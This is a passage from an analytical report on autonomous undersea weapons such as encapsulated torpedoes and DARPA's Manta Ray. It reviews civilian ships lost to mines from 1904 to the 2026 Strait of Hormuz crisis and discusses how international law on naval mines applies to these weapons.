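An armed pod would have one advantage over CAPTOR. Once at the surface, its payload could radio back a picture and wait for someone to approve the attack or call it off. A person could make this decision only if the designers included a radio link, the enemy failed to jam it, and the navy accepted the delay and the risk of discovery. A navy that expected jamming might prefer a weapon that attacks if it receives no reply.

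The release order also loses its value as supervision if the weapon waits after receiving it. A missile that launches within minutes acts on a fairly recent human judgement, but a torpedo that surfaces, sinks to a shallower depth and listens for a week relies on an old one, as a mine does. DARPA presented "simultaneous operation across great distances" as an attraction of the pods, and one order could release dozens of payloads. This is efficient for unarmed drones, but with weapons a single decision would cover dozens of attacks in places that the officer could hardly check one by one.

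### Manta Ray and other vehicles

DARPA's later Manta Ray programme developed a long-endurance vehicle that can travel by itself. DARPA's *Manta Ray* describes the goal as building a large underwater vehicle that carries payloads on long missions without depending on crewed ships or ports. It also lists research on harvesting energy from the sea and on resisting corrosion and marine growth, problems a UFP pod would have faced too.

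Northrop Grumman built a full-size prototype that saves energy by gliding. It changes its buoyancy to sink or rise, and its shape turns some of that motion into forward travel. According to Northrop Grumman's *Manta Ray*, it can also "anchor to the seafloor and hibernate in a low-power state". The company does not say for how long.

The prototype went through sea trials off Southern California in February and March 2024. DARPA's *Manta Ray UUV Prototype Completes In-Water Testing* (2024) reports that it operated underwater using its buoyancy system, propellers and control surfaces, but doesn't mention anchoring or hibernation. For now, the claim that it can hibernate on the seabed rests on the manufacturer's description, and there is less public test evidence for it than for the UFP riser's brief stay in the deep ocean.

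If hibernation works, Manta Ray would be easier to supervise than a pod. It could wake, come up to use a radio, take new orders and go back down, or go home when a war ended. Each trip would use energy and risk discovery, so an owner who valued secrecy might order few. A vehicle that failed to wake would be as hard to recover as a failed pod, and probably much more expensive.

The Manta Ray prototype has several payload bays, but DARPA has named no weapon for them. If a navy armed such a vehicle and it woke only on command, it would resemble a UFP pod, with the same gap between release and attack. If it could instead wake and fire when its own sensors detected a submarine, it would be an encapsulated torpedo that could change position. Neither DARPA nor Northrop Grumman has published what wakes Manta Ray.

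*Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the British vehicle Excalibur launched an American heavyweight torpedo in September 2026. The launch shows that a large uncrewed vehicle can already carry and release a full-size torpedo, but not that it could choose a target or fire after months on the seabed. Lockheed Martin, one of the five UFP companies, entered its Lamprey vehicle in the LANTERNFISH exercise to show that it could survey, disrupt and deliver payloads without satellite navigation, according to the company's *What's Next for LampreyMMAUV™?* (2026). No public test appears to have combined long hibernation on the seabed with the launch of a weapon.

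## Neutral and civilian ships hit by mines, from 1904 to 2026

No navy is publicly known to have fired an encapsulated torpedo in war, so the evidence on how long-dwell weapons harm bystanders comes from ordinary mines. Many of those mines were crude, and some governments laid them to hit civilian ships. The number of victims is therefore a poor guide to the risk a weapon like Hammerhead poses to bystanders, but the cause of each loss may be more useful.

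Six causes account for most cases: the mine could not distinguish one ship from another, it broke from its mooring, its owner lost track of it, it stayed live too long, nobody warned shipping, or the owner meant to hit civilian traffic. Many cases had more than one cause.

### Mines that broke loose

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid moored contact mines around Port Arthur, on the coast of neutral China. Some of the mines broke loose and kept sinking Chinese junks and fishing boats after the war ended. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the Chinese government's delegation put the toll at 500 to 600 dead. The delegation was arguing for limits on mines and gave a round figure without a list of ships, so the true number could be quite different.

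A contact mine that breaks its cable becomes more dangerous to neutral and civilian ships, because it stays live but drifts away from the place its owner charted or warned ships about.

Mines also drifted across the Black Sea after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. One turned up near the Bosphorus on 26 March, and the Romanian navy destroyed another on 28 March. Russia's security service said that several hundred Ukrainian mines had broken from their cables. Ukraine accused Russia of releasing old Ukrainian mines that it had captured in Crimea in 2014. At an assumed speed of half a knot, a mine would take about four weeks to drift the 340 nautical miles from Odesa to the Bosphorus. The first discovery came 30 days after the invasion, which is consistent with either account.

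The Black Sea casualties are few, and it is often unclear whether a drifting mine was responsible. The Estonian-owned cargo ship *Helt* sank off Odesa on 3 March 2022 after an explosion that may have been a mine, and all six crew survived. That September a drifting mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper without injuring anyone. In December 2023, according to Ukraine's military, a Russian mine injured two people on a Panama-flagged bulk carrier heading for a Danube port. Only the mine that damaged the minesweeper had clearly broken its mooring or been deliberately released. The merchant ships could have hit mines that were still where they had been laid.

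### Mines that could not tell ships apart

Neutral countries lost many ships in the First World War, but the totals are a poor measure of losses to mines. Norway, for example, lost about 2,000 sailors, most of them to submarines, and some ships vanished without witnesses.

On 18 November 1939 the Dutch liner *Simon Bolivar* struck German mines off Harwich, on England's east coast, and sank, killing more than 80 of the roughly 400 people on board. Three days later a mine sank the Japanese liner *Terukuni Maru* nearby, though everyone survived. Both countries were neutral at the time. Germany had begun laying its new magnetic mines in these waters and had not told neutral captains where the mines were.

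If these were magnetic mines, as most accounts assume, they worked as designed. Requiring a second influence would not have saved either liner, and a test for size would have favored a liner over a destroyer as a target. A public warning might have saved them, but British ships would also have learned which waters to avoid.

### Mines that outlasted the war

On 11 June 1948, three years after the war in Europe ended, the Danish passenger steamer *Kjøbenhavn* hit a leftover mine off Jutland, and 48 people died. In January of the same year, a mine had sunk the ferry *Joo Maru* in Japan's Inland Sea, killing more than 150. American aircraft had mined those waters in 1945, and some of the mines had no sterilizers.

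A working sterilizer, a timer that disables a mine after a set period, would probably have prevented both disasters. Neither navy had anything to gain from sinking a ferry in 1948, and preventing that did not require a mine that could classify ships.

Mine clearance is rarely complete. In 1918 the American and British navies laid about 70,000 moored mines between Orkney and Norway. Sweepers sent to remove them the next year accounted for fewer than half. The rest had presumably sunk, exploded or drifted away, but nobody knew what had happened to each one. Scott Savitz, a mine-clearance researcher at RAND, told Finley, Toropin and McHugh (*Mine warfare and mind games*, 2026) that some areas remain uncleared from both world wars because the work takes so much time and money.

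These ferry disasters, like the mine strikes off China, killed far more people than any of the deliberate attacks on shipping described below, partly because a ferry carries hundreds of passengers while a tanker carries a few dozen crew. Civilians also return in peacetime to waters they avoided during the fighting.

### Mines laid to hit civilian ships

In July 1984 merchant ships began reporting explosions in the Gulf of Suez and the Red Sea. Published counts of damaged ships, which sailed under many flags, range from 16 to 19. None sank and nobody died. The *Ghat*, a Libyan cargo ship, is the ship most suspected of laying the mines. It had passed through the Suez Canal in early July and took unusually long to complete its voyage. Several navies searched the area, and a British team recovered a modern Soviet-made bottom mine.

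Nobody had announced a minefield in the Red Sea in 1984, and no war was being fought there. Whoever laid the mines apparently wanted to hit any ship that passed, as did the Americans behind the mining of Nicaragua's harbours that same year. The mines' poor ability to distinguish between ships did not hinder that aim.

The same is largely true of the "tanker war", the part of the Iran-Iraq war in which both sides attacked shipping in the Persian Gulf. On 24 July 1987 the *Bridgeton*, a Kuwaiti supertanker sailing under the American flag, hit a mine near Iran's Farsi Island while American warships were escorting it. The damaged tanker kept going, and the warships followed in its wake because a mine could do more harm to them than to the larger tanker.

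In August, mines appeared outside the Gulf, off Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates, where tankers anchored to wait. One damaged the tanker *Texaco Caribbean*, and another sank the small supply boat *Anita*, killing six people. Iran denied laying mines against shipping, but in September American helicopters caught the Iranian vessel *Iran Ajr* laying them at night, and a boarding party found more on its deck.

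On 14 April 1988 the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a contact mine whose design dated from 1908. The blast broke the ship's keel and injured ten sailors. Divers later found other mines nearby with serial numbers in the same series as those of the mines on the *Iran Ajr*. The *Roberts* was a warship, but a tanker on the same course would also have set off the mine.

### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

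Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and on 2 March an official of Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. Rumours of mines spread before there was good evidence of any. On 11 March the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a multinational naval office that advises merchant ships, had no confirmed sign of mines in the shipping lanes. It could not establish what had caused an explosion near the waterline of the ship *Mayuree Naree* (JMIC, 2026).

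American officials said that Iran started laying mines that month. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, denied it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In late April, Finley and colleagues still thought it unclear whether Iran had laid any mines. They quote the naval scholar Emma Salisbury as saying that "you just have to make people believe that you've laid mines".

By then American officials were giving more detail. They told the *New York Times* that crews in small boats had laid the mines "haphazardly", according to NDTV's *Iran Unable To Reopen Hormuz As It Lost Track Of Mines*. They said Iran could not find all the mines because it might not have recorded every position and some could drift. Chihi, in *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?*, points to a remark by Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, that the strait would reopen with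 regard to "technical constraints". That sounds like an indirect admission, but he could have meant other obstacles. Apart from his remark, the claim that Iran lost track of its mines comes from officials of a government at war with it.

The Americans were not sure where the mines were either. A US Navy advisory in mid-April warned that the threat in parts of the strait was not fully understood, according to Al-Monitor's *Mine threat in parts of Hormuz not fully understood* (2026). Pentagon officials told Congress that clearing the mines would probably take six months.

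Physical evidence of mines emerged slowly. JMIC reported that a navigational warning on 26 May described a suspected floating mine. In June the centre confirmed one mine close to the recommended southern route along the coast of Oman, but considered the route itself clear. Intertanko, a trade association of tanker owners, said about 80 mines remained in the main channel (The Maritime Executive's *JMIC Warns of Confirmed Mine in Hormuz as Uncertainties Continue*). By early July, ships had reportedly seen at least two mines near the southern route.

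Politics delayed the clearance as much as the mines did. In a June memorandum with the United States, Iran promised to remove the mines, but the agreement collapsed first. Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, had meanwhile insisted that clearance was Iran's sole responsibility. Britain and France won Oman's consent for a limited operation in Omani waters, announced on 4 July. New attacks on tankers set the operation back within days, according to gCaptain's *Hormuz Strikes Threaten Progress on Europe’s De-mining Mission* (2026).

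Meanwhile, the US Navy's underwater drones had scanned the central channel and located more than 100 objects that looked like mines, and private contractors had removed or detonated the mines. On 25 August President Trump announced that the main shipping lane was clear. Two American officials confirmed this to Axios (*Trump: Mines fully removed from Strait of Hormuz*) and said Iran had laid "dozens" of mines there. If Intertanko's figure of 80 was about right, a fair number of the suspect objects were probably not mines.

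The announcement came about four months after the Pentagon's six-month estimate. It covered only the central lane of the strait, and a cleared lane can be mined again. The Pentagon declared the southern lanes clear at the end of October, according to Inquisitr's *Strait of Hormuz tanker explodes after sea mine strike, Iran says* (2026), an AI-assisted rewrite of a CBS News report.

### The tankers Iran says its mines hit

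On 26 July Iranian state media announced that a "violating" tanker had hit a mine and exploded outside Iran's approved route. The Maritime Executive's *As Diplomacy Picks Up, Iran Claims Mine Strike on Ship* adds that Iran had warned of mines in both the central lanes and Omani waters. No such strike appears among the 80 incidents JMIC had confirmed across the region by 4 August.

The later claims follow the same pattern:

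- On 17 October the Guards said that two tankers had caught fire after hitting mines. State media put each cargo at about 2 million barrels of crude. There was no independent confirmation, according to MarineLink's *Two Oil Tankers Hit Mines While Crossing Strait of Hormuz* (2026).
- In mid-November Iran reported three more incidents (CNA's *Iran reports three incidents of oil tankers hit by mines in Hormuz* (2026)).
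- The Guards said that five tankers hit mines on 1 December. They placed one of these near the Omani port of Khasab, as MarineLink's *Two Oil Tankers Hit Sea Mines in Hormuz, Iran Says* (2026) reports.
- On 2 December Iran's regular navy reported a tanker on fire that morning and another the previous afternoon. Some of these may be the same ships that the Guards had counted.
- The Guards claimed another tanker on 3 December and three more the next morning. Reuters could not verify the latter report, carried in gCaptain's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards Say Three Oil Tankers Hit Naval Mines* (2026).
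- On 6 December they said that a tanker had switched off its tracking systems, ignored warnings and struck a mine, according to Sputnik's *IRGC Says Oil Tanker Strikes Mine in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report.

The Guards alone claimed at least ten mine strikes in six days. A Reuters photograph does show smoke rising from a vessel in the strait on 2 December, but maritime security agencies often attribute such incidents to unknown projectiles, and they report fewer of them than Iran does (gCaptain, *Iran Says Tanker Catches Fire After Hitting Sea Mine*, 2026). In late October, for instance, a projectile hit a tanker near Oman while Iran was reporting several vessels on fire (Hilotin, *Tankers hit by unknown projectiles in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

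Mines play a very small part in the independent record up to the summer. JMIC attributed none of the 75 incidents it listed between 1 March and 26 July to a mine, although a few could have been caused by one. On 14 May, a livestock carrier exploded and sank off Limah, in Oman, and all 14 crew survived. On 26 May, an explosion outside a tanker's hull, close to the waterline, spilled fuel east of Muscat. JMIC gives no cause for the first incident and classes the second as an attack.

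Traffic through the southern channel also supports this. American officials told Axios that more than 500 ships had used it in the 30 days before the August announcement, and that Iranian drones or missiles had hit about 2 percent of them. They mentioned no mine strikes. If each passage had independently carried a 0.6 percent chance of hitting a mine, the chance of at least one strike in 500 passages would have been 95 percent. But the officials had a reason to make the route look safe, and Iran could have laid more mines since.

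Iran has a motive to blame mines. In July, President Trump threatened to destroy a bridge or a power plant for every ship attacked in the strait. *After two quiet days, oil tanker hits mine in Strait of Hormuz* (Ben Ari, 2026) points out that Iran could deny attacking a ship damaged by a mine, and that it was unclear how Trump would respond. Blaming mines also frightens captains away from the Omani route and towards the Iranian one, where Iran has charged some ships for passage.

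Every ship in the claims was breaking Iran's rules, but this is a weaker reason to doubt them than it seems. A mine can't detect whether a ship has permission, but if Iran keeps its own route clear and mines the others, only ships that break the rules will hit mines. Damage surveys would be better evidence, because a mine normally damages a ship below the waterline and a drone usually strikes above it. This is difficult to check because the Guards rarely name the ships.

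Iran very likely laid mines in the strait, since the US Navy's clearance effort would be hard to explain otherwise. It is much less certain that any particular tanker hit one. The October, November and December claims rest on Iranian statements, and some of the reported mine strikes may have been missile or drone attacks.

### Sorting the cases by cause

The table lists the main causes of each case and judges how much it can teach about an encapsulated torpedo made to attack submarines.

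| Case | Main causes | Value as a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| China's coast after 1904–05 | Broken moorings, no expiry | Limited, because the mines fired on contact |
| Neutral liners, 1939 | No discrimination, no warning | Good |
| Ferries, 1948 | No expiry | Good |
| Red Sea, 1984 | Deliberate attack, no warning | Poor, because the harm was intended |
| Persian Gulf, 1987–88 | Deliberate attack, no warning | Poor, because the harm was intended |
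| Black Sea since 2022 | Broken moorings or deliberate release | Limited, because many of the mines fired on contact |
| Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | Deliberate attack, lost records, possibly broken moorings | Good on records, otherwise poor |

Every vessel in these cases was on the surface. An encapsulated torpedo that reliably ignored surface ships would have spared nearly all of them, which is a strong point in favour of weapons like CAPTOR. The Navy has published no figures on how reliably such weapons ignore surface ships. A neutral submarine would face the same danger as the *Simon Bolivar* did, because it would resemble a valid target and the weapon could not identify its nationality.

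Failure to expire is the other cause that good engineering could largely remove. A weapon that sterilizes itself on time, or whose battery runs out soon afterwards, should not sink a ferry three years after a war. Hammerhead is therefore very unlikely to stay dangerous for as long as a contact mine, although its working life is not public.

A buoyant torpedo container can break loose from its anchor, as a moored mine can. It would be less deadly adrift, because a ship that bumped into it would probably not set off the torpedo, which has to launch and find a target first. But until its timer or battery ran out, its acoustic sensors might still be active in waters its planners never considered. A designer could make the container disable itself when it leaves its set depth. No public document establishes whether Hammerhead does so.

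Lost records could become a bigger problem with uncrewed vehicles. Iran's crews laid their mines from boats in a fairly shallow strait, where they could fix their positions by satellite, and reportedly still lost track of some. An uncrewed vehicle can't use satellites while submerged, so clearance crews might have to search a larger area at greater depth. The Hormuz clearance also relied on sonar to find objects in a known shipping lane, which is much easier than searching the open ocean for an unannounced minefield.

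Secrecy would also leave ships at risk of getting no warning, since a navy with a hidden barrier has the same reason to stay silent as Germany had off Harwich. Iran, by contrast, loudly announced its mined areas, and the warnings helped drive ships onto a route it controlled, which complicates the usual assumption that warnings protect shipping.

Better sensors cannot prevent a deliberate attack on civilian ships, because the weapon's owner chooses the targets. The price of an encapsulated torpedo might discourage its use in such an attack, since a government that only wants to frighten tanker crews can do so with old contact mines and a speedboat.

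## The law on mines and torpedoes at sea

Only one treaty deals specifically with naval mines, and states concluded it in 1907, when contact mines were their main concern. Lawyers assessing an encapsulated torpedo therefore have to work out which of its rules apply and fill the gaps with customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law.

### Hague Convention VIII

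The deaths off China's coast after the Russo-Japanese War helped bring about the treaty. The dominant naval powers wanted to ban mines, especially unanchored ones, while rising navies wanted to keep them for blockades and to slow pursuers. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop for legal experts, describes the treaty as a compromise. It restricts how navies build and use mines but doesn't ban them.

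Article 1, in the text on the U.S. State Department website, sets three rules. An unanchored contact mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target. The one-hour limit lets a fleeing warship drop mines in front of its pursuer. A mine drifting at half a knot travels at most half a nautical mile before it becomes harmless.

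Article 2 forbids navies from mining an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". The word "sole" makes this a weak rule, since a government can nearly always claim a military purpose as well.

Under Article 3, a state that uses anchored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do its utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. The article doesn't define "limited", so it could mean a week or a year. If the state stops watching the mines, it must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. A neutral state that mines its own coast has a stricter duty under Article 4, because it must warn shipowners in advance.

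When the war ends, Article 5 requires each state to do its utmost to remove its own mines. A state that anchored mines off an enemy's coast must tell that enemy where they are, and the enemy then clears its own waters.

Article 7 greatly limits these rules because the convention applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party, so a single ally that never ratified it could release all the others. The Dutch government's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, the official list of parties, shows that Chile signed without ratifying and that China joined only in 1917. According to Haines's *1907 Hague Convention VIII* (2014), the treaty has never strictly applied in any war. Its parties had promised to reopen the subject within seven years after it took effect, but by then the First World War had begun.

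### From contact mines to influence mines

The treaty covers "automatic contact mines", so read literally it says nothing about influence mines such as CAPTOR and Hammerhead.

Lawyers nevertheless apply the principles of Hague VIII to influence mines, because the danger the treaty addresses is the same whether a neutral ship touches a mine or only passes over it. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, explain that the law now depends more on how armed forces use a mine than on its type. Letts (2014), in *Beyond Hague VIII*, draws four principles from the treaty and from custom. A state may use mines only for a legitimate military purpose. It must keep some control over them, or be able to make them safe if it loses control. It must give notice of its minefields, and it must record their locations so that someone can clear them later.

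Customary law also avoids the problem of Article 7 because it binds states whether or not they joined the treaty. For example, Plotnikov (2025) could not establish with certainty whether Ukraine has accepted obligations under Hague VIII, but found strong grounds to believe that the country complies with the treaty and the related custom in practice.

Three manuals are meant to set out this customary law. Lawyers and naval experts wrote the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1995). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes it as non-binding. *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, first published in 2023, is intended to restate existing law without proposing improvements. In *David Letts on the “Updated Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare”* (2025), Letts reports no major doctrinal change in the manual's second edition.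 The US Commander's Handbook (NWP 1-14M) gives the American position and is the source of the distinction between armed and controllable mines.

The manuals agree on most of the rules for mines but disagree on how to apply the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the 1982 treaty that defines maritime zones and rights of passage, during a war. The San Remo Manual tries to accommodate UNCLOS, whereas the Newport Manual gives priority to the law of naval warfare wherever the two conflict. This matters most in straits, where a government at war wants to control water that neutral ships use.

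### Mine, torpedo or both

An encapsulated torpedo fits the usual definition of a mine while it waits on its mooring. The San Remo Manual defines a mine as an explosive device laid in the water, on the seabed or beneath it to damage or sink ships or to keep them out of an area. This definition does not depend on how the explosive reaches the ship. The US Navy also lists Hammerhead, an encapsulated torpedo, as a mine.

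No treaty defines a torpedo. According to Nasu and Letts, the negotiators of 1907 distinguished torpedoes from mines by what engineers could then achieve. Engineers could make a torpedo harmless after it missed, but an anchored mine stayed dangerous indefinitely. Nasu and Letts cite CAPTOR as one example of how technology has eroded that distinction. They expect the designer's intent to settle most cases, so an autonomous underwater weapon meant for a single use would probably count as a torpedo. But their article is mainly about vehicles that travel to their targets, and the test of intent works less well for a weapon that spends nearly all its life at anchor.

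The most sensible reading is that the mine rules apply to the container from the moment a navy lays it, and the torpedo rule applies to the torpedo it releases. If the whole weapon counted as a torpedo, its owner could leave it in place for months with no duty to warn shipping, record its position or remove it. If it counted only as a mine, no specific rule would govern a torpedo that missed. No international court appears to have decided the question.

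Lawyers disagree about what should happen if the container breaks loose. The Chatham House summary says that a mine capable of discrimination need not become inactive, because its owner should have programmed it to attack only lawful targets. The San Remo Manual makes no such exception. Neither does Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues* (2026), which says that anchored mines must become harmless if they break free.

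The stricter rule is better for an encapsulated torpedo. At half a knot, a container with 100 days left on its timer could drift up to 1,200 nautical miles. The owner would lose little by disabling it, since a container that has left the barrier no longer defends it. Whether Hammerhead disables itself when adrift is still unanswered, and the question therefore matters legally as well as technically.

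The torpedo rule depends on when a homing torpedo has "missed". Read strictly, the 1907 text would require it to become harmless after its first failed pass, so a Mark 46 that turned round to search again would break the rule. States are more lenient in practice. As Nasu and Letts explain, a torpedo must sink or otherwise become harmless once it has run its course, which for CAPTOR would be about eight and a half minutes after launch. They add that this point is hard to identify for a weapon that navigates by itself. A state could claim that a large vehicle hunting for a week was on its course the whole time, and the rule would then give other ships very little protection.

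UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship with a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, which on a plain reading excludes an uncrewed minelaying vehicle such as Orca. Nasu and Letts object that the definition dates from 1907, when nobody was thinking about uncrewed vessels. If states accepted Orca as a ship, it could pass through another country's territorial sea under the right of innocent passage, but would lose that right once it released a mine, because UNCLOS forbids launching any military device during such passage. A mine or torpedo has no right of passage, and its presence in another state's territorial sea without consent violates that state's sovereignty.

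### When the attack comes months after the decision

The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives. The US Marine Corps handbook states that a weapon is unlawful if by its nature it cannot be aimed specifically at such objectives. This requirement is easier to meet at sea than in a city because the target is the vessel, not the individuals aboard. Just Security's Q&A explains that an enemy warship is always a military objective and that an attacker doesn't have to warn it first.

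Nearly every enemy submarine that an anti-submarine weapon meets in wartime will be a lawful target. The exceptions are a submarine that has clearly surrendered and one in neutral waters. Letts thinks a mine is most unlikely to recognise people who are out of the fight unless someone sends it that information. A neutral submarine is not a lawful target either, unless it does something to lose its protection, and the weapon may be unable to distinguish it from an enemy submarine.

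Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with the most detailed rules for protecting civilians, mostly does not cover fighting at sea unless it affects people or property on land. Letts therefore relies on customary law for the principle of distinction. He is less sure that customary law includes the protocol's duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If it does, he writes, the duty is "particularly problematic" for mines, because the owner may learn this long after losing the ability to act on it.

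How the law applies depends on when the attack takes place. If it takes place when the navy lays the weapon, as the San Remo Manual suggests, planners have to judge the likely harm once, for the whole arming window. If it takes place when the torpedo leaves its container, nobody is there to make that judgement. The attack could also be continuous, and the owner would then have to keep checking whether the field was still justified. Letts raises this last possibility and finds no clear answer.

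He also concludes that proportionality, the rule against causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, has "limited relevance" to mines. A state can't know who will be aboard the ship that eventually hits one. Just Security's Q&A, by contrast, lists proportionality among the rules that mines must satisfy.

Letts's argument is incomplete because the rule concerns the harm an attacker should expect, which planners can estimate without knowing which ship will be hit. In the earlier example of a weapon with one torpedo, the chance of hitting a non-target was 30 percent over 180 days and 23 percent over 90. If each such hit killed ten people, a field of 50 weapons would kill an expected 150 people over 180 days and 115 over 90. The law sets no threshold for how many deaths are excessive, but planners can compare these figures with the military value of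 the extra 90 days, and they should do so before the weapons leave the depot.

The same reasoning applies to a ceasefire. An owner with a working remote control could disarm the field, and would have no good excuse for leaving it armed. Without one, the owner could argue that by then it could not stop the attack. The legal question would then be whether the owner took reasonable precautions when it laid a weapon that would stay armed for so long and that nobody could recall.

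The duty to search for shipwrecked sailors applies to warships but not to mines. According to the US Marine Corps handbook, a submarine that can't search should at least report the position of possible survivors. If a Hammerhead mine replaces the submarine, there may be nobody nearby to report that an attack has happened.

### Warning and secrecy

The duty to announce a minefield conflicts with the wish to surprise an enemy submarine. The 1907 text requires a state to give notice once it stops watching its mines, and permits delay only for military needs. A navy that lays a silent weapon from an uncrewed vehicle stops watching it almost immediately.

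Governments can interpret the exception for military needs very broadly. Chatham House notes that a state doesn't automatically break the law by failing to warn at once. A state could argue that a barrier against submarines is useful only while it is secret, so military needs never permit a warning. It is hard to believe that the negotiators meant an exception about timing to cancel the duty to warn, as this argument would.

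An owner can also keep the secret by claiming that no warning is necessary. The San Remo Manual excuses an owner from giving notice if the mines can detonate only against military objectives. Chatham House describes a narrower exception, for controlled mines that the owner uses only against such targets. Just Security's Q&A mentions neither exception and says that the owner must give an effective warning as soon as military conditions allow.

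Under the San Remo version, Hammerhead's owner would have to show that the weapon can't attack a neutral submarine. This claim is much stronger than saying the weapon ignores merchant ships, and no published test supports it. The exception is therefore not a safe basis for keeping a Hammerhead field secret, unless the field is somewhere neutral submarines don't go.

A warning doesn't have to reveal where each mine is, because Hague VIII requires notice only of danger zones. Letts also considers it a legitimate ruse to announce a minefield that doesn't exist. An owner could therefore declare several zones and mine only one. Neutral submarines would know where to be careful, while the enemy would have to avoid or search all the zones. The owner couldn't declare zones freely, though, because Just Security's Q&A says that belligerents must keep mined areas reasonably limited and let neutral vessels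 pass through or around them safely, as far as military needs permit.

Secrecy about minelaying is hardest to justify in a neutral country's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea extending up to 200 nautical miles from its coast in which it controls fishing and other resources. According to Chatham House, a state at war may lay mines there, but it must notify the neutral country and respect its rights to those resources.

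### Corfu Channel and Nicaragua

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albania's territorial sea, and more than 40 sailors died. The next month the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent and removed 22 mines. Britain took the case to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states.

The court ruled against Albania in 1949 without establishing who had laid the mines. It found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should have warned approaching ships. It based the duty to warn on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", rather than on Hague VIII, because the two countries were at peace. It later ordered Albania to pay about £844,000.

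The ruling matters for secret minefields because knowing about the mines was enough to make Albania responsible. A government that let an ally lay encapsulated torpedoes in its territorial sea in peacetime, and kept quiet about it, could be liable for a ship the torpedoes sank, even if it owned none of them.

The court also ruled that Britain's sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. Chatham House considers that part of the judgment weaker today, because UNCLOS now gives ships a right of transit passage through international straits that bordering states may not suspend. A country whose ships can't get through might now have a good case for clearing the mines itself. But the workshop considered the law unsettled where a strait overlaps the territorial waters of the state that laid the mines.

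In 1984 the United States secretly arranged for mines to be laid in and near Nicaraguan ports. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the court held that this was an unlawful use of force. It also held that the United States had committed a separate breach by failing to "make known the existence and location of the mines laid by it" (quoted in Letts).

Neither case arose from an ordinary war between two navies, so a government at war could argue that it has more freedom to delay a warning. Letts replies that the underlying duty to protect peaceful shipping is customary law and applies in war too. He is probably right about the duty, but the judgments give little guidance on how long a belligerent may delay a warning.

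### Lawyers on the Strait of Hormuz

Just Security's Q&A applies these rules to the mining of Hormuz. It concludes that Iran could lawfully lay mines in its own territorial sea during the war, but not in a way that effectively stopped neutral ships from passing through the strait. It also says that a belligerent may not mine neutral waters, so the legality of any mines on the Omani side depends on whether Oman was neutral.

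Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded*, written in April as the United States began its blockade of Iranian ports, is harsher. It accuses Iran of failing to take precautions, notify mariners properly and make the mines harmless, though some of these charges are stronger than others.

The failure to take precautions is the most serious charge if the reports are true, because a state that doesn't record its mines can't warn ships accurately or clear the mines later. But the evidence that Iran kept poor records comes mainly from American officials. The charge about notification is more debatable. Iran did warn of mines and published charts of routes it considered safe, and the 1907 treaty calls for notice of danger zones, not exact positions. *Mined and Blockaded* replies that those routes brought ships under the control of the Revolutionary Guards, who also threatened to destroy vessels that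 passed without permission, and such a threat hardly counts as a safety notice.

The analysis of removal is partly premature, because the duty to remove mines arises mainly when the fighting ends, and in April the fighting had only paused. Iran still had to do its utmost to make its mines harmless within a limited time, which would be very difficult if it had lost track of them. The owner of an encapsulated torpedo could face the same difficulty if the vehicle that laid it sank with the only accurate record of its position.

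Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, sets out a possible defence of Iran, which is that it is not bound by the right of transit passage. Iran signed UNCLOS but never ratified it. On this argument, transit passage was part of a bargain among the treaty's parties, not simply a record of existing custom, and even if it later became custom, Iran had exempted itself.

Slides from the U.S. Naval War College take the opposite view and trace the customary right to the Corfu Channel judgment. They add that Iran and Oman jointly proposed the strait's shipping lanes in 1968 and that the strait stayed open throughout the Iran-Iraq war. This history is good evidence that Iran accepted regular international traffic, but weaker evidence that it accepted every part of the transit regime as law. The United States hasn't ratified UNCLOS either, so it has to argue from custom.

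Even if Iran won this argument, it would still have to warn shipping, record minefields and keep mines out of neutral waters, because those duties come from other rules.

Lawyers also disagree about who should clear such a strait. Traditionally, the states that fought the war clear the mines, but *Evolving Legalities of Post-Conflict Mine Clearance* (2026) describes multinational operations as increasingly prominent. According to Chatham House, a neutral state that sweeps lawful mines on the high seas during a war breaches its duty of impartiality, but it may sweep unlawful ones to protect innocent shipping. Britain and France avoided this problem off Oman by getting its consent.

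In an ordinary territorial sea, UNCLOS requires a foreign submarine to travel on the surface and show its flag, so a neutral submarine that obeys the rule should be safe from a weapon that attacks only submarines and ignores surface vessels. In an international strait, the main naval powers hold that the right of transit passage allows submarines to pass submerged. A barrier of such weapons across a strait, the kind of place where navies most want to lay one, would therefore endanger neutral submarines that were using the strait lawfully.

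### Laying mines in peacetime

The rules are stricter before a war begins and depend on where the mines lie and whether they are armed. The table follows Chatham House's account.

| Place | Armed mines | Controlled mines, not yet activated |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own territorial sea | Lawful temporarily for security, with a warning | Lawful, probably without a warning |
| Another state's waters | Unlawful without consent | Unlawful without consent |
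| International waters | Generally unlawful, though the United States claims an exception for self-defence | Disputed |
| International straits | Unlawful | Unsettled |

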